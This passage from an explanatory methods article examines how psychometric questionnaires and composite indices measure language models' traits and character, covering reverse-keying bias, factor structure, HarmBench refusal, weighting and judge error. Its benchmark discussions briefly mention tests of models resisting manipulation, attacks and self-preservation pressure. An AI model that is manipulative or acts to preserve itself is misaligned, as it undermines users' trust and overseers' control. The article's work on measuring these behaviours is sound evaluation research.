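Meyer and colleagues checked this pattern on the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of risk preference, which included self-reports and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation among items in the models' answers, compared with −.41 in people's. When few or none of the items were reversed, the models' answers had an alpha of .85 to .96, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a good scale. When the keying was balanced, the average correlation among items fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −.52. Alpha can be negative because a short balanced test has more pairs of oppositely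 keyed items than pairs keyed alike. Across ten prompting conditions, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average inter-item correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95.

Replacing self-reports with tasks did not help. A model that tends to choose the option labelled "B" will look consistently risk-seeking if B is always the risky lottery, and inconsistent if the risky lottery is sometimes A.

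This mechanism doesn't explain the high reliabilities that Serapio-García and colleagues found, because the IPIP-NEO has nearly balanced keying. A more likely explanation is that changing a model's self-description produces trait-like differences in its answers, which are mostly missing when different models answer as themselves.

### Choosing the items to get the profile

Model B from the earlier example has a trait level of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of +1. If a researcher tests its extraversion with only forward-keyed items, it scores 4. If she uses only reverse-keyed items, it still answers 4, which becomes a score of 2 after recoding. She can therefore report B as an extravert or an introvert, depending on which items she keeps. Model A, which has no bias, scores 4 either way.

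Meyer and colleagues compared forward-only and reverse-only profiles on the 14 instruments that had enough items of both kinds. Under their equation, the gap between the two scores is twice the size of the bias. The average size of the bias was .09 for the average person and ranged from .15 to .99 across models, averaging .23 for proprietary models and .48 for open ones. The bias was also larger on the risk instruments than on the personality scales, so a model's risk profile would be especially easy to manufacture by choosing which items to include.

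It isn't clear where the bias comes from. Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, whereas sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, would probably push them all towards agreement. Each model's bias is fairly stable within one questionnaire but less stable between different kinds of instrument. A model that keeps picking high numbers has a disposition of a sort, but not one that a personality test is supposed to detect.

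Meyer and colleagues list other limits. They tested each model in its default state with randomness off, covered only personality and risk, and left out habits such as preferring extreme answers. They also can't say whether the problem is in the models or the questionnaires, since an item such as "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life. Other researchers have found five coherent factors with items written for language models, so questionnaires designed for models may not fail as those designed for people did.

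### Looking for human traits in the answers

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had already found a similar bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They gave each model a 50-item Big Five test and subtracted its average on the reverse-keyed items, after recoding, from its average on the forward-keyed items. This difference, which equals 2b in Meyer and colleagues' notation, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models. It averaged close to zero in a sample of just over a million people. GPT-4's difference was higher than 89 per cent of theirs, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

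They then gave the models 100 short personas and the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire, to see whether five traits would emerge from the answers. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which a researcher specifies which latent variable each item should reflect and checks how closely the implied correlations match the observed ones. One measure of the match is the comparative fit index (CFI), for which .95 is a common minimum.

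None of the models produced the five-trait structure. When GPT-4 could see its earlier answers, its alpha averaged .92 across the five traits, but a factor model with one latent variable per trait had a CFI of only .78. For Llama 2, the figures were .94 and .49. A researcher who reported only alpha would have concluded that both sets of scores were dependable.

The human data did not fit this simple model either, with a CFI of .79. People's answers fitted acceptably, or nearly so, once the model allowed for three narrower facets within each trait and a general tendency to agree. When Sühr and colleagues tried this fuller model on the language models' answers, it did not converge. The comparison still favours people, but GPT-4's poor fit to the simple model would not by itself have distinguished it from them.

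*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people with three GPT models. It used the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, which covers six traits including honesty-humility, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. The researchers collected 401 sets of answers from each model, varying the randomness of its output. The six-trait factor model fitted the human data poorly but produced interpretable estimates. For GPT-3.5 it produced impossible estimates, with correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it produced none. When the researchers instead derived the factors from the data, the first factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. These items covered quite different traits and were apparently grouped together because of how they were worded.

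Their study also shows that the averages alone would have been misleading. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, and someone who saw only that score might have declared it dangerous. But its sadistic cruelty correlated +.40 with its honesty-humility, while in people the correlation was −.33. GPT-4's correlation was −.22, similar to the correlation in people. A researcher who checked only the correlations among averages would probably have accepted the questionnaires as valid for GPT-4, even though its answers did not have the structure that averaging requires.

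This is weaker evidence against traits than it may seem. Peereboom and colleagues treat each model as a population and each set of answers as one member of it, an assumption they admit may be wrong. If GPT-4 is a single respondent, the 401 sets of answers mostly show how its answers vary. A person who filled in the same questionnaire 401 times might not reproduce the six traits either, but that wouldn't mean she had no personality.

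### One refusal score or several?

In questionnaires, models describe themselves, so the failure of questionnaires might have little to do with how models behave. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for a trait in samples of models' behaviour instead. HarmBench is a set of requests for harmful material, and the public leaderboard HELM Safety reports one HarmBench score for each model. The researchers asked whether a single tendency to refuse such requests could account for the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items.

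They used item response theory, which uses an item's properties, such as its difficulty, and a model's position on one or more latent dimensions to predict whether the model will pass the item. They set aside a fifth of the responses and compared how well different versions predicted them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower values are better. Predicting the overall pass rate of .67 every time would give a log-loss of about .63. The best version with one dimension achieved .322. A version with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text achieved .258, and one with a dimension for each of seven kinds of harm achieved .255.

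The copyright items were the most distinct. A model's ability to reproduce a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. But the result does not depend entirely on these items. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, two dimensions predicted the remaining responses slightly better than one (.278 against .293).

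They also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If one tendency produced all the responses, models with the same overall level of refusal should be equally likely to pass any given item, whichever company made them. Instead, the two companies' models differed on 13 items after being matched on overall refusal. When the researchers matched them separately on each of the three kinds of request, a difference remained on only one item. The single score may therefore have combined different behaviours. The researchers caution, though, that matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers, because those scores come from the same items.

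HarmBench responses are much more coherent than the questionnaire answers. Performance on direct requests correlated .785 with performance on requests embedded in a scenario, and the copyright dimension correlated .451 with direct requests and .603 with embedded ones. A broad tendency to refuse could still underlie all three. If performance on embedded requests were a perfect indicator of that tendency, and the other two dimensions were related only through it, those two would correlate .785 × .603 = .47, which is close to the .451 that Stewart and colleagues estimated. So the audit rules out a single dimension as the whole explanation but is compatible with a general trait that has narrower ones beneath it.

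The evidence is also limited because two language models judged the responses, a response passed only if both gave it a perfect score, and models from one company are not independent of each other.

### What a failed scale shows

A trait model can fit badly because the items are poor measures of the trait, so bad fit alone doesn't show that the score is a composite. Suppose someone puts four broken thermometers in each of fifty rooms and finds that the readings don't correlate. She would conclude that the thermometers were bad, not that temperature is an index made of their readings. Incoherent answers to an extraversion questionnaire may likewise come from a bad reflective scale, and there may or may not be an attribute that a better scale would detect.

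Alternatively, the models may have the trait but hardly differ in it, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong respondents, as Peereboom and colleagues may have done. None of these explanations is a reason to use the average as a composite.

The components of a composite may correlate in any way, so incoherence among them can neither refute nor support a composite reading. Evidence against a trait removes one reason for reporting the average but does not provide another.

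### Why good fit cannot settle the direction of the arrows

Even if the answers had been coherent, they could still have come from separate habits. A developer might have trained three such habits into a family of models, varying the amount of training for each habit from version to version, and the habits might happen to correlate exactly as they would if one latent variable caused them. Any fit statistic calculated from those correlations would be the same in both cases.

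Stenner and colleagues discuss a 1979 study in which Perline, Wainer and Wright applied a Rasch model to data on 490 prisoners. The nine yes-or-no items included whether a prisoner had a high school diploma, had no history of opiate use and planned to live with a spouse or children. The overall fit was acceptable, though some items were unstable, and Perline and colleagues suggested that the items might measure an ability to complete parole without violations. Stenner and colleagues think the score is much more plausibly a composite. It is hard to see how an ability to complete parole could have caused someone to earn a diploma years earlier.

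Answers can also be consistent because they influence each other directly. Sühr and colleagues found an average alpha of .94 when Llama 2 had its earlier answers in context, compared with .85 when it was given each item alone. Some of the extra consistency may have come from the model matching its earlier answers. Neither the reflective equation nor the composite equation includes such an effect.

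Experiments can provide stronger evidence than correlations. Serapio-García and colleagues used adjectives to prompt models for more extraversion, and the extraversion score rose. This result is compatible with both a trait and a composite, because the researchers chose adjectives to cover the separate facets of each trait. "Talkative" could have raised the answers about talking and "energetic" the answers about energy, without an underlying extraversion trait affecting both. It would be more informative to prompt only for talkativeness and check whether the answers about energy rose too. Even a rise would not be conclusive, because a model could have learned from its training text that people describe talkative characters as energetic.

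### Adopting a composite

The evidence counts against reading a default model's score on a human questionnaire as a trait, most strongly for open models. But no pattern of correlations could establish that the score should be read as a composite. Reading it that way is a choice, and whoever makes it has to state which components belong in the score, how to combine them and what the result is for.

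HarmBench could meet this requirement. An organisation might define an index as the share of these 398 requests that a model handles safely, as scored by two named judges, and use it to choose a model for a public website. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. The organisation would still have to defend its choices. Because 100 of the requests concern copyright, weighting all requests equally gives copyright about a quarter of the total, which might suit a publisher but would make little sense for a laboratory worried mainly about chemical weapons.

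An extraversion questionnaire that has failed as a trait scale is harder to defend as a composite. Its owner can rename the average an "extraversion index", and it will exactly summarise the answers. But model B would still score 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones, and renaming the average gives no reason to prefer either set. Balancing the keying would cancel most of the bias and leave B with a 3, but the owner would still need a reason to measure how a language model rates its enjoyment of parties. To measure how sociably a model behaves with users, she would need components that record sociable behaviour, which the questionnaire lacks.

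## How is a character index built, and what can make it wrong?

Suppose a company wants a candid language model to help its bookkeepers, and decides to build a candour index from samples of several models' behaviour. An IZA discussion paper for economists, following Mazziotta and Pareto (2016), divides building a composite index into four steps: define the construct, select the variables, transform them if needed, and choose how to aggregate them. With language models, someone also has to write the tasks and score the responses before the scores can be aggregated.

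Published indices of model behaviour differ in these steps. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores how well models support people's lives in seven areas, from health to faith. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests whether 24 models stay honest, safe and open to correction when a user or a situation pressures them not to. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that ranks models on hazardous behaviour.

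| Index | Components | How they become one number |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Seven dimensions, 1,229 questions | Geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) |
| Petrova and Burden's benchmark | Six categories, 904 scenarios | Percentage of scenarios passed, with the mean score on a 1–5 scale beside it |
| Risk Index | Six tests | Arithmetic mean from 0 to 100, where lower is safer |

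### Defining the domain

The company might define candour as telling users what they would want to know, even when it is unwelcome. This definition does not include accuracy, because a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training isn't hiding anything. It also does not require bluntness, since a model can gently tell a bookkeeper that her figures don't add up.

An index's purpose justifies its definitions, so two builders with different purposes can reasonably define the same word differently. Hilliard and colleagues use the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's definition of flourishing, "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". People disagree about what makes a life good, and *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) presents a version of the benchmark that judges models from a Christian perspective. The same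 advice to someone who has lost a sense of purpose could score well on one version and badly on the other.

### Choosing the components

The company picks four components:

1. saying when it is unsure of an answer
2. correcting users' factual mistakes
3. admitting its own mistakes
4. criticising users' work honestly

Each behaviour in the index should be part of candour as the company defined it, not just something that tends to accompany candour or causes it.

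The seventh dimension of the Flourishing AI Benchmark, faith and spirituality, shows how easily an index builder can confuse a cause of flourishing with a component of it. VanderWeele chose his original domains because nearly everyone wants them and wants them for their own sake. He left out religious community because he treated it as a pathway to flourishing, like family, work and education. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing Barna Group research which found that people with an active church community tend to flourish more. That finding is a reason to study faith as a possible cause of flourishing, but if it were enough to make faith a component, family, work and education would qualify too.

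They also argue, more convincingly, that many religious people regard communion with God as part of flourishing. This supports including faith, at least in an index for those people. Including faith affects the results, because it was one of the dimensions on which the 28 models they tested did worst. The best models reached only 72 out of 100 overall.

### Writing the items

The items in a component are a sample of the behaviour it covers, so the builder has to decide what to sample from. If the company wants to know how often a model will admit its mistakes at work, it should draw tasks from its bookkeepers' ordinary requests. If it wants to know how a model behaves at its worst, it should look for difficult cases. The two samples can give very different percentages for the same model.

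Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, chose difficult cases to test how models use financial data tools. They had leading models attempt about 15,000 queries, then selected 800 so that 45 per cent of those at each level of difficulty were failed attempts. This helps to separate strong models from weak ones, but a model that scores low on the test wouldn't necessarily do as badly on an analyst's usual questions.

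Petrova and Burden generated many of their scenarios automatically and had people review them, and wrote others by hand based on documented incidents. A hundred participants rated a sample of the scenarios for realism, and the average was 4.10 out of 5. Plausibility scored lowest, at 3.86, which Petrova and Burden attribute to deliberate attacks that ordinary users would rarely attempt.

The items also need to be written so that a model can't score well by habit. For the second component, half of the users' claims should be true. If they were all false, a model that disputes everything would get full marks, much as a model that favours high numbers looks extraverted on a questionnaire where high numbers always indicate extraversion.

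### Scoring the responses

Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge to score each conversation from 1 (exactly the behaviour the scenario was designed to catch) to 5 (an exemplary response). To check the judge, they had five people score each of 50 conversations. The mean human score correlated .84 with the judge's score and differed from it by about half a point on average.

People and the judge agreed less about the reasons for their scores. Each scenario came with a list of good behaviours and a list of problems, and both had to mark the ones they saw. Petrova and Burden measure agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge misses something people marked or marks something they did not. F1 was .69 for good behaviours but only .11 for problems. A judge can evidently match people's scores while penalising different things, which is a problem for anyone using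 the component scores to find out what a model does wrong.

The builder also has to decide whether to keep each scenario's score or reduce it to a pass or fail. Petrova and Burden count a 4 or 5 as a pass and rank models by the percentage of scenarios passed. Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 passed almost the same share, 66.7 and 66.6 per cent, but Grok's mean score was 3.72 and Kimi's was 3.81, so Grok's failures or its passes must have scored lower on average. Grok ranks eighth by pass rate and eleventh by mean score. Prolific, the company that publishes the leaderboard, says the average gives more detail. The pass rate is the better summary for someone who cares only whether behaviour is acceptable, and the mean is better if a severe failure matters more than a mild one.

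### Putting the components on one scale

The company scores each component as the percentage of tasks that a model handled candidly. Two of the models do as follows.

| Component | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Says when it is unsure | 90 | 68 |
| Corrects users' mistakes | 80 | 68 |
| Admits its own mistakes | 30 | 68 |
| Criticises users' work honestly | 80 | 68 |

Percentages are already comparable in one sense, since every component runs from 0 to 100 and a higher score is always better. Many indices combine scores that are not comparable in this way. FinTrace has nine metrics. Three run from 0 to 1, and an LLM judge scores the other six from 1 to 5. Cao and colleagues normalise the judged scores to run from 0 to 1 and average all nine metrics. Their published totals are consistent with dividing each judged score by 5, which turns the worst possible score into 0.2 instead of 0.

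The rule does little harm here, because the 13 models stay in the same order if the worst rating is scored as 0 and the best as 1. But the score of the weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, falls from .41 to .29, so its published total makes its performance look better than it was.

A common alternative is to standardise each component by subtracting the average across models and dividing by the standard deviation. This stops a component from dominating merely because models differ widely on it, but it makes the comparison between two models depend on which other models are in the set. Suppose the standard deviation across all the models that the company tests is 10 points for admitting mistakes and 15 for each of the other three components. Model A leads Model B by a total of 46 points, or 3.1 standard deviations, on those three components and trails by 38 points, or 3.8 standard deviations, on admitting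 mistakes, so Model B comes first. If the company then tests a few more models that almost never admit a mistake, and the standard deviation of that component rises to 20, Model A's deficit shrinks to 1.9 standard deviations and Model A comes first, even though neither model has changed.

The company has good reason to keep the percentages, because ten more lapses per hundred tasks matter just as much to a bookkeeper regardless of how other models perform.

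### Setting the weights

*A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) describes several ways to set weights in medicine, including inferring them from people's choices. In a discrete choice experiment, patients might choose between a treatment that adds more years of life and one that better preserves urinary function. After many such choices, a regression estimates how much each attribute matters to them. The company could ask people to choose between an assistant that admits nearly all its mistakes but flatters their work and one that admits few of its mistakes but doesn't flatter their work.

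Researchers who use these methods disagree about whose preferences should count. In medicine, the choice is between patients and the general public. For a character index, it might be between bookkeepers and auditors, and a bookkeeper may well value tact more than the auditor who has to sign the accounts.

Another approach is to estimate the weights statistically from an outcome, so different outcomes give different weights. In the third, the builders choose the weights. The original Human Development Index, for example, deliberately gave longevity, education and standard of living equal weight. Avila and colleagues cite the view that equal weights are the right default when no theory supports unequal ones.

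An equally weighted score still depends on how the builder divides the domain into components. If the company split "admits its own mistakes" into mistakes of fact and mistakes of arithmetic, and Model A scored 30 on both, A's average across the five components would be 62 instead of 70. Doubling the weight on the original component would have the same effect.

The number of items can set the weights, as with the copyright requests in HarmBench. Petrova and Burden's pass rate gives each scenario the same weight, so non-manipulation, with 239 scenarios, makes up 26 per cent of the total. Robustness to attacks, with 75 scenarios, makes up only 8 per cent, though they describe it as a weakness in every family of models. Weighting the six categories equally would double robustness's share and probably lower most models' scores. Petrova and Burden say non-manipulation has more scenarios because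 it covers a broad range of tactics. That is a reason to write more scenarios, but it doesn't make non-manipulation three times as important as robustness.

### Combining the components

The order of Models A and B depends on the company's rule.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 70 | 68 |
| Arithmetic mean, double weight on admitting mistakes | 62 | 68 |
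| Geometric mean, equal weights | 64.5 | 68 |

B ranks first once admitting mistakes has about 1.21 times the weight of each other component, so the double weight is more than enough.

With an arithmetic mean, a high score on one component offsets a low score on another at a fixed rate. Avila and colleagues call this cancellation and warn that it can hide a particularly important component. A total also discards most of the profile. For example, three items on five-point scales have 125 possible sets of answers but only 13 possible totals.

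Sometimes a strength in one area should offset a weakness in another. Suppose the bookkeepers face the four kinds of situation equally often, and every lapse does the same harm. An equally weighted mean is then the percentage of situations in which they get a candid response. Model A responds candidly in 70 per cent of situations and Model B in 68 per cent, so A is the better choice despite its poor record on admitting mistakes.

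If one kind of lapse does more harm than another, its weight should rise in proportion. A mistake that an assistant doesn't admit may end up in the accounts, while a bookkeeper whose report gets undeserved praise can still show the report to a colleague. A company that thinks the unadmitted mistake is twice as harmful should give it double the weight and choose B.

A different rule is appropriate when the components are needed together. Suppose every job calls for all four kinds of candour and a single lapse spoils it. If lapses are independent, the proportion of jobs that go well is the product of the component scores:

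Model A: .90 × .80 × .30 × .80 = .17

Model B: .68 × .68 × .68 × .68 = .21

The geometric mean is the fourth root of this product, so it always ranks models in the same order as the product. Raising any one score by a given percentage has the same effect on the geometric mean. One extra point on Model A's score of 30 for admitting mistakes therefore raises the mean about as much as three extra points on its score of 90 for saying when it is unsure.

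Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean to penalise heavily any model that is harmful in one dimension. It penalises imbalance, but high enough scores on the other components can still offset a bad one. If Model A had kept its 30 for admitting mistakes and scored 100 on everything else, its geometric mean would have been 74, ahead of Model B. Someone who considers a 30 unacceptable should set a minimum, say 50 on every component, and compare averages only among the models that meet it.

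The geometric mean also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the company had used ratings from 1 to 5 and divided them by 5, as FinTrace apparently does, the two models' scores would all move towards 100, and the low scores would move most. B's lead would shrink from 3.5 points to 1.3. The arithmetic mean is safer when a scale has no meaningful zero.

FinTrace shows the problem with letting one component offset another. Qwen-3.5-9B was the worst of the 13 models at choosing the right tools, but it got perfect scores for making no duplicate tool calls and taking no unnecessary steps, and those two scores make up more than half of its total. Cao and colleagues explain that weak models can look efficient because they call very few tools. Efficiency only matters if the model does the job, so it would make more sense to score it only on the tasks that a model completes.

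### Trying other weights

The builder can't always defend one set of weights against every alternative, but she can check whether her conclusions depend on them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) did this in *Plausible but Not Valid* for an index that raises the same issue, although it measures how well 37 models imitate people answering a workplace survey rather than the models' character. Its weights are .25 for the distribution of answers, .25 for the correlations among them, .20 for reliability, .20 for the indirect effect of attitudes to change on work performance through engagement, and .10 for differences between demographic groups. They fixed these weights before collecting any responses from the models, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results.

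A ranking that used equal weights correlated .99 with the original ranking. One that put half the weight on correlations, half on reliability and none on the rest correlated only .50 with the original.

The original weights were already almost equal, and no weight changed by more than .10, so a correlation of .99 is unsurprising. The second alternative discards components that had 55 per cent of the original weight, so it is arguably a different index. Still, the check shows that a reader who cares mainly about correlations and reliability shouldn't rely on the published ranking.

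It also shows which of the paper's conclusions depend on the weights. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates survey data without a language model. When they fitted the copula to the same sample of people that the models were imitating, it beat every model under all the weights they tried. When they fitted it to other people, it scored about the same as the best model under the original weights (.82 against .81), but well below it (.70 against .80) when the weights favoured indirect effects and group differences.

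Cao and colleagues found much less movement in the rankings. They left out each of the nine metrics in turn, gave the four metric groups equal weight, and replaced the mean with the median. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls with every pair of models that changes places, never went below .974. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so at most one pair changed places.

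One reason is that the models differed greatly in overall quality. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first, had the best score on six of the nine metrics, so only very uneven weights would displace it. Another is that the alternatives tested were milder than dropping three of five components. The ranking of models A and B is much less stable, because A is ahead on three components, B is far ahead on the fourth, and their totals are only two points apart.

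A builder who reports such a check should include weights that a sensible critic might propose, such as a higher weight on admitting mistakes in the candour index.

### Exact sums of inaccurate scores

Sensitivity checks take the component scores as given, but the scores can be wrong. Edwards objects that formative models treat every item score as exact, because their only error term belongs to the construct. People misremember, misread questions and get distracted, and researchers make coding mistakes. He thinks it would be remarkable if even reported parental income exactly matched what the parents earned. Ignoring these errors biases the estimated coefficients, as it would in an ordinary regression.

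He is right about the errors, but an index with chosen weights has no estimated coefficients to bias. Its equation is exact only in that the total follows from the scores. A builder can estimate the error in the scores and calculate its effect on the total without assuming a latent trait. The error in the candour index is the difference between the published total and the total that accurate component scores would give. One accurate score would be the percentage of all relevant tasks in which the model actually admits its mistakes.

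Suppose that the error in each of n component scores has a standard deviation of σ, and that any two errors correlate ρ. With equal weights, the error in the index has a standard deviation of

σ √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

For the candour index, n is 4. We assume σ is 8 points, about what chance alone would produce if the company scored Model B on 35 tasks per component.

| Correlation between component errors | Standard deviation of index error |
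|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| .5 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 8.0 |

Averaging four components with independent errors makes the index twice as precise as its components, because the errors partly cancel. If a single judge is too lenient or too harsh by the same amount on everything, that error doesn't cancel, and averaging four components is no better than using one.

Even independent errors are large compared with the two-point gap between Models A and B. If each model's index has an independent error of 4 points, the difference between the two indices has an error of 5.7 points, and two equally candid models would differ by at least two points about 72 per cent of the time. The two-point lead is therefore not a good reason for the company to choose A over B, even if it is sure that it wants an arithmetic mean with equal weights.

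The geometric mean is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to error in a low score. If Model A's true score for admitting mistakes is 38 instead of 30, an error of one standard deviation, its arithmetic mean rises by 2 points but its geometric mean rises by almost 4, to 68.4, which would put A narrowly ahead of B. An index that uses a geometric mean therefore needs the most thorough testing on its weakest components.

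Using four times as many tasks would halve the error due to chance but would not change the judge's error. Several features of published indices make it likely that their components share errors. The judges of the Flourishing AI Benchmark score each response on its main dimension and any others they consider relevant, so one misjudged response can affect several components. Petrova and Burden used one judge to score all six categories in their benchmark. They report that models which do well on one behaviour tend to do well on others, with self-preservation as the main exception, and conclude that alignment is a unified construct. Some of this correlation could come from the judge giving higher scores to certain models' writing styles.

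Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found signs of a similar effect. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a scoring format or task structure ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did.

A comparison of two models can be wrong if the judge scores them differently for the same behavior. A judge that adds 8 points to every component of both models makes each look more candid than it is, but leaves the gap between them unchanged. If it adds the 8 points only to Model A, because it scores A's confident style as frankness, A gains 8 points on the other model without being more candid. A high correlation between human and judge scores across conversations does not rule this out, because a judge can generally score good responses above bad ones and still score one model slightly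 too high throughout.

So the judge has to be checked model by model. Petrova and Burden tested whether Claude favoured Claude models, which took the top two places, and found negligible favouritism. Cao and colleagues had a second judge from a different developer rescore all 13 models, and only two adjacent pairs changed places. They also had six people score 90 attempts by three of the models without knowing which model was which, and the scores put the models in the expected order. This human check could catch a mistake that both judges share, but it covers only three models and three of the nine metrics.

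### Missing content and misleading names

An index can have accurate component scores and still leave out something important. Suppose an assistant enters most of a month's invoices but skips a few without saying so. The component for admitting mistakes doesn't quite cover this, because every entry the assistant made may be correct. If the company added a fifth component for reporting unfinished work, and Model A scored 50 on it and Model B scored 75, the equally weighted means would be 66 for A and 69.4 for B, and B would come first.

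According to the IZA discussion paper, omitting a variable is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The company can't find such an omission by rescoring the responses or examining correlations among components, because the missing behaviour isn't in the data. It has to compare its components with its definition, ask bookkeepers what they would want an assistant to tell them, and record complaints that no component covers. Petrova and Burden used a version of this approach by drawing their list of behaviours partly from a public database of AI incidents.

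Some omissions are deliberate. Hilliard and colleagues state that their benchmark does not assess whether a model recognises when to defer to a human expert. This is a reasonable limit for a broad index, but someone choosing a model to answer questions about symptoms would need to test that ability separately.

A name can also mislead even when the scores are accurate and the builder has included everything she intended. The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, contains over 58,000 questions about social bias. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) uses it to test for discrimination and reports both a bias score and an accuracy score, which is the percentage of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A model that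 favours no group may still get these questions wrong by misinterpreting them. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

Comparing an index with other benchmarks can expose a misleading name, but only if the other benchmarks are named accurately. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks named for the same concept often agreed only weakly. They note that two benchmarks may disagree because one is bad or because their builders had different, equally valid ideas of the concept. Strong agreement with a measure of something the name excludes is therefore more informative than weak agreement with benchmarks of the same name.

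The candour index could go wrong in the same way as BBQ. A model can correct a user's mistake about tax law only if it knows the law, so the second component might reward knowledge, which the company's definition excludes. To check, the company can ask each model the same factual questions without the user's mistake and keep only the tasks where the model answers correctly. If Model A's score for correcting users rises from 80 to 95 on those tasks, most of its apparent lapses in candour were due to a lack of knowledge.

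## Can an index compare different models?

The company's candour index gives Model A 70 points and Model B 68. A manager who concludes that A is more candid than B could mean three different things.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A's published score is higher than B's | The same formula for both models and correct arithmetic |
| A has more of what the index defines | Tasks that represent the domain, scoring that treats both models alike, and a gap larger than its error |
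| A has more of the trait in the index's name | All of the above and a definition that matches the name. If "trait" means an attribute that produces the answers, also a reflective model that holds for both A and B |

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) describes what test developers must show before claiming that one person has less science literacy than another. The scores must reflect science literacy and not, say, mathematical ability, and the difference must not come from chance or something irrelevant. A claim that one model is more candid than another, as the index defines candour, needs the same kind of support. If A scores higher only because it knows more tax law, the claim that it is more candid is false.

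Federiakin also doubts that a sample of tasks can ever represent a broad attribute. People use mathematical reasoning in infinitely many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of questions covers them all. This objection is weaker against a narrow index, because the company's bookkeepers make a finite number of requests each month and a random sample can represent them. But the objection is a good reason not to infer candour in general from the index.

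### Comparing trait scores

Psychometricians who compare groups on a trait scale check for measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the latent variable in the same way in every group. They usually test three levels, using the reflective equation with an intercept τᵢ (tau) for each item:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

- **Configural invariance:** the same items reflect the same latent variables in each group. Without it, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, researchers cannot compare scale scores at all.
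- **Metric invariance:** the loadings λᵢ are also equal. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that researchers can then compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients across groups.
- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts τᵢ are equal too, so researchers can compare group averages.

Suppose a kindness item has a loading of 1 in two families of models, but an intercept of 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, because the second family's developer trained its models to describe themselves as kind. Two models with an agreeableness of 4, one from each family, would then have expected answers of 4 and 4.5. Comparisons would be sound within each family but off by half a point between them.

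*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) shows that even configural invariance can depend on the model. The researchers compared people's Big Five answers with those of language models simulating them. When the models had only demographic information, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss passed the configural check. The researchers had to remove an openness item for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and items including four reverse-keyed agreeableness ones for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These models were imitating people, so the result may not apply to models that answer as themselves.

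Someone choosing between two models is comparing individuals, not group averages. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that scalar invariance is not enough for this. If a scale averages items with loadings of 1 and intercepts of 0, the expected trait level of a respondent with score S is

E(η | S) = ωS + (1 − ω)κ

where κ (kappa) is the average trait level in the respondent's group and ω (omega) is the share of the variance in scores that the trait accounts for. Suppose two models both score 4.0. One comes from a family with an average of 4.2 and an omega of .9, so its expected level is 4.02. The other comes from a family with an average of 3.0 and an omega of .6, so its expected level is only 3.6.

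Comparisons between individuals therefore also require equal averages and equal omegas, although Sočan finds that the distortion can be small if the omegas are high and similar. With language models, it isn't clear which group to use, because a model belongs to a developer's family, a size class and a generation, and each of these groups could give a different estimate.

### Comparing composites

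Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2016), in *Testing measurement invariance of composites using partial least squares*, designed a separate procedure for composites, called MICOM. It has three steps, which SmartPLS's *Measurement Invariance Assessment (MICOM)* summarises for users of its statistical software:

1. **Configural invariance.** The researcher inspects the set-up to make sure that both groups have the same indicators and the same model.
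2. **Compositional invariance.** The researcher estimates the weights separately in each group, calculates composite scores with both sets of weights, and correlates the two sets of scores. She then repeats this after shuffling respondents between the groups at random. If the original correlation is significantly below 1, the two groups have different composites.
3. **Equal means and variances.** The researcher compares the composite's mean and variance between the groups, again using shuffled groups to judge what chance would produce.

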